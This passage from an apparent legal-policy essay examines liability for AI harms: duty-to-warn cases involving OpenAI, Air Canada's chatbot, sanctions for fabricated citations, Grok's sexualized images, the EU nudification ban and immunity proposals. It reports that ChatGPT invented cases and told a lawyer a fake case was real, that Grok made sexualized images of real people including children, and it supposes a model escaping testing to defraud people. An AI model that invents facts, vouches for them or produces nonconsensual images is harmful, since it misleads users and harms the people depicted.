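Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. His office demanded records including lists of the company's managers and ChatGPT staff on three dates, one of them the day of the shooting (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). In June, the state also filed a civil suit accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*).

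In September, Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products take part in crimes. The penalties include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in Florida. The legislature won't consider the proposal before March 2027 unless it holds a special session, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

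The proposal would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the product, which could include a deployer that had no say in the model's safeguards. Uthmeier's office didn't release the full wording, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), so it isn't yet clear whether a company that reports the user in time would escape punishment. If it wouldn't, the law would give companies more reason to block dangerous requests but not much more reason to call the police.

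### Does knowing about a danger create a duty?

American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976) made an exception. A student told his university therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. The California Supreme Court held that when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

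In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI denies that it has any such duty, and it has a decent argument. A therapist has professional training, sees a limited number of patients and knows them personally, while OpenAI's reviewers see excerpts from a few of its hundreds of millions of users. The plaintiffs can reply that a user may tell a chatbot more than they would tell a therapist, and that OpenAI had set up a team to judge this kind of danger.

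Even a therapist's duty has limits. In 1980, the California Supreme Court found no duty to warn where a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood. A 1985 state law then restricted therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. If courts applied the same limits to OpenAI, the three sets of cases would look quite different.

| Case | What the monitoring did | Was there an identifiable target? | OpenAI's position |
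|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged stalker | Flagged and suspended him, then a reviewer overruled it (alleged) | Yes, the chats named people (alleged) | It suspended the account once it heard of the situation |
| Tumbler Ridge | Flagged and banned her, with no report to police | OpenAI says it saw no credible, imminent plan | It had no duty to tell the police |
| Florida State | Failed to flag him (alleged) | A campus, but apparently no named person | It could not have known and had no duty to warn |

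The alleged stalker's ex-girlfriend has the strongest claim under Tarasoff. The Tumbler Ridge families could have trouble even if a judge treated OpenAI like a therapist, unless the chats pointed to the school.

The families have other arguments. They accuse OpenAI of aiding the attack, since the rule about strangers protects people who fail to help but not people who contribute to the harm. IT之家 notes that denying a duty to warn is different from denying what the chatbot wrote. Someone who takes on the job of protecting others can also be liable for doing it carelessly, at least if people relied on that protection or the carelessness made the danger worse. British Columbia may be invoking this rule when it says that OpenAI promised to protect the public.

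The plaintiffs must also prove that a warning would have prevented the harm. The province claims in its complaint that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the tragedy. A call might have, but the therapist in Tarasoff did tell the police, and his patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

### When it is cheaper not to look

OpenAI's staff read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats and banned her, so the company can't claim, as it can with the Florida gunman, that it could not have known about her. The better its monitoring works, the fewer cases it can defend by claiming ignorance. This is the Prodigy problem again, except that the issue is knowledge of a dangerous person rather than control over posts.

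Suppose ten users a year will each cause 1,000 of harm unless someone reports them to the police. Monitoring costs 500 and flags six of them for review. Reviewers report four and wrongly clear two, so monitoring prevents 4,000 of harm. The developer's own costs depend on the liability rule.

| The developer is liable for | Without monitoring | With monitoring | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
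| Dangerous users it reviewed and didn't report | 0 | 2,500 | Not looking |
| Those, plus users whom reasonable monitoring would have found | 6,000 | 2,500 | Monitoring |
| Nobody, if its reviewers acted in good faith | 0 | 500 | Not looking |
| Only users it missed because it didn't monitor | 6,000 | 500 | Monitoring |

Under the first rule, monitoring users exposes the developer to more liability. Mall's theory leads to the second rule because it treats the lack of a flag as a defect in its own right. The third rule, which protects honest mistakes, lowers the cost of monitoring but doesn't make it profitable. OpenAI already monitors its users, so it must have other reasons to, such as its reputation. If those reasons are worth 1,000 to a developer, it will monitor under the third rule and stop under the first.

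The last rule works best in this example, but it requires courts to tell an honest mistake from a careless one. In the stalker case, a court would ask whether the reviewer read the names in the chats before overruling the flag. Complete protection for reviewers would also remove the pressure to hire good ones.

### A duty to report, with protection for honest mistakes

Lawmakers could require developers to report credible threats and protect developers from lawsuits over reports made in good faith. American law already does this for child sexual abuse material. An online service that finds such material must report it to a national clearing house, and the law protects the service from most lawsuits over the report. Services don't have to search for the material, but OpenAI still sent 75,027 of these reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier, according to its published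 figures.

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a broader duty. A hosting service must promptly tell the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The act doesn't impose a general duty to look for such information, so companies that aren't already monitoring still have an incentive to stay ignorant. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

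Reports of violence are harder to standardize than reports of abuse images. Software can match a known image against a list, but what looks like a threat may be a joke or part of a novel. If the law punished companies heavily for missing a threat but not for reporting needlessly, they would report almost everyone their software flagged. A good-faith rule would therefore have to protect reasonable decisions not to report, as well as reports.

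### False alarms and privacy

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate system mostly flags harmless people. Suppose that 80 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that the system flags 72 of them and one in every 100,000 other users. It would then flag about 8,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be planning an attack.

Human review makes a big difference. If reviewers recognize 65 of the 72 attackers and clear 99% of the innocent people, the police get about 145 reports, of which 80 are wrong. If the company loosens its criteria so that reviewers report 70 of the attackers but also 5% of the innocent people, the police learn of five more attackers but also get reports on 320 more innocent people, or 64 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting, but it also means sending armed officers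 to the homes of frightened teenagers, possibly leaving them with police records that last for years, and taking police time away from the real cases.

BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes another conflict, between public safety and people's privacy from companies and governments. People ask chatbots about things they would be afraid to raise with anyone else, and some may stop if they think the company could call the police.

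Research on therapists suggests that this could lead to more deaths. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted laws like Tarasoff at different times and reported in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. His explanation is that such laws can keep dangerous patients out of treatment. Chatbots aren't a treatment, so the figure may not apply to them, but the study is a reason to start with a narrow duty and measure its effects.

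### Models that nobody monitors

Monitoring works only where the developer or deployer can see the conversation. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer can't see what they ask, close their accounts or warn the police. Investigators may still find chats on a computer they seize, but usually only after the harm has happened. Tougher reporting rules for hosted chatbots could push some dangerous users towards downloaded models. Hosted services would probably lose some of the most careful planners first and keep the impulsive users, who are easier to catch.

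## When the deployer or user answers alone: Air Canada, invented citations and Grok

In the suits over ChatGPT, OpenAI is the main target because it both trains the model and runs the chatbot. Other disputes have focused on deployers or users, such as an airline whose chatbot misinformed a customer, lawyers who filed court decisions that an AI model had made up, and people who asked the chatbot Grok to undress strangers in images. The AI systems did little to prevent the harm in these disputes, so they give some idea of what deployer and user liability can achieve with little help from safeguards.

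### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the website's chatbot, customers who had already traveled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and sent in a claim on November 17. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after the trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

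In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, though reports often attribute that wording to Air Canada, and he called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, for which the airline was responsible, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

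Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two addition errors in the ruling made the award C$20 lower than its own figures imply.)

The claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness. A deployer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could in principle defend itself, much as OpenAI did in the Walters defamation case by pointing to its warnings and its efforts to reduce errors. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no supplier, filter or test results to consider. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may well have been a much simpler program. The case is good evidence that a company can't disown its chatbot, but it doesn't show how a court would treat a deployer that relied on a well-tested filter, and a small claims decision doesn't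 bind other courts.

Unlike many victims, Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Without it, the tribunal would have had to decide whether to believe Moffatt's account of a conversation that only Air Canada might have stored.

The award gives companies only a weak reason to be careful. Suppose the chatbot had misled 100 passengers into overpaying by $650 each, and five of them had sued and won the same amount as Moffatt. The airline would have paid out about $4,000 and kept nearly $62,000 in extra fares. The embarrassing publicity probably hurt Air Canada more than the damages did. The correction didn't depend on the ruling either. In February 2023, a year before the tribunal's decision, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

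### What a supplier's filter would have missed

The filters on a model from OpenAI or Google may not prevent this kind of mistake today. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that such filters mostly catch obvious problems, such as threats, hate speech or requests for something clearly illegal. They don't assess whether an answer meets a legal standard. A chatbot can give wrong financial advice or treat customers differently by race without using a word that a filter would block.

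Burt and colleagues work for Luminos.AI, a company in this field, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that filters aren't enough. But their argument fits the Air Canada case well. The chatbot's answer was polite, plausible and harmless in itself. It was wrong only because Air Canada's policy was different, and a developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses can't know all their refund rules.

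Some safeguards compare a chatbot's answers with a set of documents. Burt and colleagues consider these checks technically limited. One might still have caught the conflict between the chatbot's answer and Air Canada's bereavement page, but only if the airline had supplied the right page and kept it up to date. Such a check makes the deployer's own care more valuable. A filter for offensive language can instead make that care look unnecessary, as with the medical chatbot whose owner dropped its reviewers.

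Burt and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers ask which risks the filters don't cover, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail. They add that red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, isn't enough either, because most conversations are ordinary. Moffatt wasn't trying to trick the chatbot. An employee who asked it 50 common questions and checked the answers against the airline's policy manual would have been more likely to find the mistake than a skilled hacker.

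### Court cases that never existed

Courts expect lawyers, unlike Air Canada's customers, to check what a chatbot tells them. In 2023, two New York lawyers representing a man who was suing the airline Avianca filed a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge in Mata v. Avianca sanctioned them, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). ChatGPT had done nothing to prevent the mistake, and when one of the lawyers asked it whether a case was real, it said yes.

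The penalty was $5,000. According to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, the judge found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court. Later judges have also been harsher on lawyers who hide an error. In 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The threat of sanctions therefore gives lawyers a reason to check for fake citations before filing and to admit any they miss.

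The Mata case made news around the world. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the story would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, a hope he now calls naive. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

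Of the 1,492 American entries in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. A few involve the courts themselves. In May 2026, Georgia's highest court threw out a trial judge's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had used fabricated decisions. It also barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

### What an invented citation costs

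Vaquill AI counted the sanctions in Charlotin's data and found that only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers include a monetary sanction of more than $1. The median amount is $3,000. Charlotin's data list a professional sanction in 116 of these entries. More than half therefore have neither, usually because the judge only issued a warning, demanded an explanation or rejected the filing.

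Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a fairly typical case from Delaware. Three lawyers broke the professional rules, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

The largest sanctions are much higher. A federal court in Oregon imposed $110,204 in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, where a lawyer had deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they were supposed to support. The judge called this a coverup. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's fake citations and later ordered him to pay almost $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). The Canadian record is C$31,150 in costs, awarded to Ontario's legal regulator, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated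 citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). These sums often include the other side's legal fees, so part of the money is compensation rather than punishment.

A median penalty of $3,000 may not be enough to make a busy lawyer check. If looking up every citation in a brief takes half an hour and the lawyer bills $300 an hour, checking costs $150. A lawyer who thinks there is less than a 5% chance of getting caught with a fake case would expect to save money by not checking. With a $110,000 penalty, checking would be worthwhile even if that chance were about one in 700. Lawyers also risk losing their clients and their license, which should matter more to most of them than $3,000. People who represent themselves have no license to lose, and judges mostly gave them warnings in the recent entries in Charlotin's database.

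Relying on a better tool hasn't protected lawyers from sanctions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. In April 2026, two federal judges in California and one in New York sanctioned lawyers who had used such tools, with fines of $1,001, $2,500 and $2,500. Vaquill AI quotes an appeals court's warning that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers".

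Professional guidance is slightly more flexible. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's output depends partly on the tool and the task. A good enough safeguard could therefore reduce the checking that the profession expects. But a lawyer who has already cited a fake case in a filing will struggle to persuade a judge that less checking was enough.

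### Did the sanctions reduce the number of fake cases?

For the first three years, cases and sanctions both rose. The American entries involving lawyers went from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October 12. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persisted despite judges' orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

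This doesn't show that sanctions are useless, because far more lawyers use AI than in 2023. In a survey Hicks cites, the share of summer associates (law students who work at firms for a few months) using AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year. If ten times as many filings involve AI and each is half as likely to contain a fake case, five times as many filings will still contain one. Courts and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake cases, and Charlotin has built a program that finds suspicious citations, so judges may now catch fake cases they would have missed in 2023.

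The number of cases involving invented citations seems to have started falling in 2026. Robert gives 462 cases worldwide for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and calls invented citations "mostly a technical issue". If he is right, developers reduced the number of cases by improving their products, after three years of sanctions had failed to do so.

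The decline may partly be an illusion. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from 2025 and earlier if the figures go by decision date. The database had only about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of the older decisions later, which raised their total by about a third. If late finds add 23% to the third quarter of 2026, it will match the first quarter's present figure. The first quarter could grow too, but it has had six more months to do so. The fourth quarter is unfinished.

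Judges may also have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them. A model that has learned not to invent cases can still misdescribe a real one, which is harder to notice and may hurt the client just as much. Charlotin's database includes misrepresented cases, but only those that somebody has noticed.

The evidence shows only that sanctions at this level didn't prevent a large increase. Nobody knows how many fake cases lawyers would have filed without them. American courts could help answer this because they have adopted different rules. Some judges require lawyers to certify how they used AI, while the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered such a rule and rejected it. Researchers would learn much more from comparing courts before and after they adopt a rule, as economists did with seat belt laws, than from a worldwide total. They would also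 need to check a random sample of filings for fake citations, since the rules might change how often judges look for them.

### Grok and the undressed strangers

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users found that they could reply to a photo of a real person and have Grok post an edited version showing that person in a bikini or a sexual pose. The victims included celebrities, ordinary users and children. On December 31, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and the number of requests rose sharply.

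*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual.

| Who estimated | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, sorted by two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
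| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit | A random sample of 20,000 images, sorted with help from AI | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualized images of men, women or children |
| AI Forensics, a European nonprofit | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women |

The last row comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The three results differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included anyone in underwear or swimwear, and men as well as women. Some of those images presumably showed people who had consented or who don't exist, so none of the estimates is a count of victims.

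The center's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualized images of children is based on 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages could shift it further. For comparison, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes had 43,000 videos at its most popular, in 2023.

### X threatened its users, then changed the model

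In the first days of January, X put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to TechSpot. It also said that it suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary. At about the same time, an admission of "lapses in safeguards" appeared on Grok's own account (Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The chatbot may have written that post itself, so it may not reflect what the company believed.

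The images kept coming until X restricted Grok. On January 8, X limited image creation on its platform to users who pay for certain features, and the number of images dropped considerably. About a week later, it stopped all users from using Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reports that the app continued to produce images that undressed real people.

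This is the best causal evidence in any of these disputes. Fading interest alone wouldn't explain why bikinis largely disappeared while leotards remained, or why the images stopped on X but not in the app. The safeguard worked where X applied it. The earlier threat against users is much harder to judge, because X changed the model within days. The threat was probably weak from the start, because it covered only illegal content, and in many countries a fake picture of someone in a bikini isn't illegal.

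The paywall may have worked both by keeping out people who weren't willing to pay and by making the remaining users' own liability easier to enforce. Those users had given X their payment details, which would help the police or a victim identify them.

The law also influenced the safeguard directly. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI promised to stop Grok's users from making pictures of real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing wherever such pictures are illegal. Under that plan, local law would determine whether Grok blocked such a request.

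### Investigations, bans and a suit against xAI

Although X blamed its users, regulators in countries including France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil opened investigations into the company. Several countries blocked Grok altogether, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Seck and Maier (2026) report that investigations of X in the European Union began almost immediately under both the Digital Services Act and data protection law.

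Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualized images that Grok had made of her, arguing that Grok wasn't a reasonably safe product. xAI sued her in return, saying that its terms of service required her to bring her claim in Texas. OpenAI also relied on its terms in the Raine case, but it argued that the user had misused the product, while St. Clair was complaining about what other people had done with Grok.

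### The Take It Down Act

The United States already had a law on such images, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

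The act would have helped less in January 2026 than its name suggests. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up their removal systems. The act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it leaves out most pictures of people in bikinis. It is also unclear who "published" an image when a user asked for it and Grok's own account posted it, since the user and xAI could each say the other did. An image that someone makes in a private app and never shares isn't published.

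Removing images on request is also slow. A platform has 48 hours to deal with a complaint, and the New York Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. At that rate, Grok would post another 400,000 in the time allowed for one complaint.

### Europe bans the tools

According to ComplexDiscovery, the United States and Britain focus on removing images that people have already posted, while the European Union targets the AI systems that make them. The EU's ban is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends its AI Act, and it has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

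A developer breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such images. It also breaks the rule if the following are all true:

1. The system's design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
2. A user can get them without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

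The regulation lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the harm. Developers must also account for easy ways around them. While the EU was negotiating the text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German research and advocacy group, pointed out that nobody can guarantee that users won't get past a safeguard. The final wording is largely consistent with this, since it bases responsibility on what was foreseeable. Developers are responsible when users get past a safeguard with simple tricks, but not when doing so takes serious technical work. Legal scholars had suggested a similar distinction for jailbreaks in the ChatGPT suits.

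Under the AI Act, whether deployers (those who use a system) break the ban depends on their purpose. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for advertisements does nothing wrong, even if the program accidentally produces a nude. A studio that gets around a filter to undress someone in an image breaks the ban, however good the filter is. The developer's safeguards and the user's responsibility therefore do not replace each other.

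The ban has a large gap, however, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who undresses a classmate's photo for fun, probably the most common offender, falls outside the ban and can be held liable only under national criminal law or in a private lawsuit. The ban also doesn't cover partly nude pictures that hide the intimate parts, so it would still allow many of the bikini images from January. X's own restriction is stricter than the EU's law on that point.

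The failure to restrict Grok very likely caused this ban, or at least brought it forward. Apps that undress people in images have existed since about 2019, and the EU's main AI law of 2024 did not mention them. Negotiators agreed on the ban in the spring of 2026, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) calls global outrage over Grok. The ban places a legal duty on every company that sells such systems in the EU.

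It is too early to say whether the ban works. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper system for enforcing it (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)).

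### Why the lawyers were easier to reach than the crowd

| | Air Canada | Invented citations | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to answer | The deployer | Lawyers and people representing themselves | Users, according to X, but regulators pursued the company |
| How a victim or court finds them | It runs the website | They sign the filing | Many users are anonymous |
| Usual or actual penalty | C$812.02 | $3,000 at the median, where there was a sum | Not known for users |
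| What happened to the harm | Not known | Rose for three years, then apparently fell as models improved | Fell on X once the model refused, continued in the app |

Liability works best against people who are easy for a court to identify and have something to lose. A lawyer signs every filing, depends on a license, and faces an opponent who has a strong incentive to find mistakes. Even so, hundreds of American lawyers cited invented cases in filings in 2025 and 2026, most of them probably through carelessness. Air Canada was just as easy to identify, but few customers would go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

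Punishing Grok's users one at a time would have been impractical by comparison. If each user made ten of the 1.8 million images, there would be 180,000 offenders from nine days, and taking just 1% of them to court would require 1,800 cases. That is not far below the 2,334 decisions on material invented by AI that Charlotin has found worldwide since 2023. X, however, reduced the number of images within days by changing a setting.

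The reasons for the harm also differ. A lawyer who trusts a research tool too much may start checking again after hearing about a colleague's fine, so sanctions and better tools can both help prevent errors. The people who asked Grok to undress strangers wanted the image and could get it for free in seconds. They hadn't become careless by relying on a filter. A refusal removes the opportunity, while liability still matters for the few determined enough to get around the refusal.

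Companies can be as hard to reach as anonymous users. The one leading undressing site that appeared to have shut down by December 2 was governed by Estonian law, so EU authorities could easily reach it. The European Commission has also formally asked Apple, Google and Meta, which have far more to lose in Europe than an obscure website, how they are preventing the spread of such tools.

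## Laws that trade safeguards for immunity, and laws that require both

The EU's ban on undressing tools requires safeguards and gives companies no immunity for installing them. Some American proposals would instead protect developers from certain lawsuits if they adopt approved safeguards or, in one bill, merely publish a safety plan. Other proposals would make developers easier to sue. Few of these proposals cover deployers and users in much detail, but they still affect both groups, because a victim who can't sue the developer will look for someone else to sue.

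### A certificate in exchange for protection

The most careful case for a trade comes from Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It would work like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that set standards for AI safety and security.
2. A developer can choose one of these bodies, which certifies the company and audits it every year.
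3. A certified developer is safe from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The private body can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can withdraw the private body's license.

Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the phone network. Someone who loses money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence. If the water's seller were liable for everything anyone later did with that intelligence, soon no one would sell the water.

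He also thinks tort law works badly. By his account, victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. Claimants also tend to sue the richest company rather than the one most at fault. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on an Anthropic model. If a business harmed someone with Manus, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue.

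Ball thinks downstream liability suits the businesses and people who use AI. His plan would replace part of the developer's liability with certified safeguards and leave everyone else's in place. A certified developer would still be liable for its own conduct, for instance if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people. Since the protection covers only tort law, the states' suits over what OpenAI promised parents could go ahead.

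AI developers already screen requests and ban accounts. This weakens the comparison with phone companies, which don't listen to calls and hang up on fraudsters. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks developers should take primary responsibility for.

The vaccine program is also an awkward comparison because it pays the people it stops from suing, and Ball's plan has no fund to do this. If the person who misused the model is anonymous or broke, the victim would receive nothing instead of half of an award. A fund paid for by certified developers would fix this but make certification less attractive to them.

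Developers might choose the most lenient private body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when a body loses its license, every developer it certified loses protection. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $200 million. The developer will avoid the lenient body only if choosing it adds more than 10 percentage points to the yearly risk of losing protection. That seems a lot to expect of the commission, since revoking a license would expose several of the largest AI companies to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Ball calls the mechanism blunt and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

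Courts would still have to decide what counts as misuse. OpenAI and the Raine family disagree about that. Under Ball's plan, the answer could decide a whole case rather than only reduce the damages.

### Weaker versions of the trade

Ball suggests two ways to soften the protection. A legislature could limit it to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, the developer would get either no protection or a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Alternatively, the legislature could replace the full protection with this presumption for all tort claims.

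A presumption of care may change less than it seems to, since a victim who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It would matter mainly if the statute required unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if judges used it to dismiss cases before victims had seen the developer's records. In the second case, people suing a certified developer could lose without seeing the evidence that its safeguards had created.

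California considered a similar trade in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private certifiers and given certified developers a defense against claims for injury and property damage. The legislature didn't enact the bill that year and instead passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but offers no immunity.

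Texas has enacted a narrow version of this trade. An AI law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defense if it finds its own violation through testing. A company that finds the violation through an internal review also has a defense, provided that it substantially follows the federal government's risk management framework for AI or another recognized one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so these defenses don't reduce private victims' rights to sue.

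The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has warned that safe harbors in proposed federal and state laws might not provide meaningful governance in return. An Illinois bill soon gave critics a good example.

### Illinois and the hundredth victim

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

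The bill covered any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta as the likely beneficiaries. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result from either someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person had done it.

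Under the thresholds, a developer could have owed less for a larger accident. Suppose an AI agent carelessly causes an accident in which each injured person has a claim worth $5 million. The developer could owe $495 million if 99 people are seriously injured, but nothing if 100 are. Ball's capped version does the opposite, giving full protection for smaller incidents and less for larger ones.

Liability arguably deters catastrophes badly, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. That is a good reason to add regulation, but a poor defense of the Illinois approach, which grants immunity at $1 billion, a sum the largest AI companies could pay.

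The bill would also have removed the developer's liability under the second route to a critical harm, where an agent acts on its own and there may be no guilty user. Victims of a weapon built with a model's help can at least blame the person who built it. Victims of an agent's actions would next blame the business that deployed it, which would typically have had no immunity because the bill protected only companies that had trained a frontier model.

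Suppose a power company's AI agent shuts down part of the grid, injuring 120 people. A court might find the developer 60% at fault, the power company 30% and a contractor with no money 10%. Illinois generally lets victims collect their whole loss from any defendant with at least 25% of the fault, so the power company could have to pay for everything, including the developer's share, even though it couldn't fix the model.

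American nuclear law limits how much the industry owes after an accident, but in return it makes nuclear companies fund insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to PPC Land. SB 3444 contained no similar requirement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, partly because insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are.

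### Does publishing a plan mean following it?

Under the bill, a developer's protocol had to summarize how the developer tests for critical harms, what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold, how it checks that its safeguards work, and how it monitors models after release. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details. It didn't have to write a new protocol for a model that it didn't reasonably expect to differ much from an earlier one.

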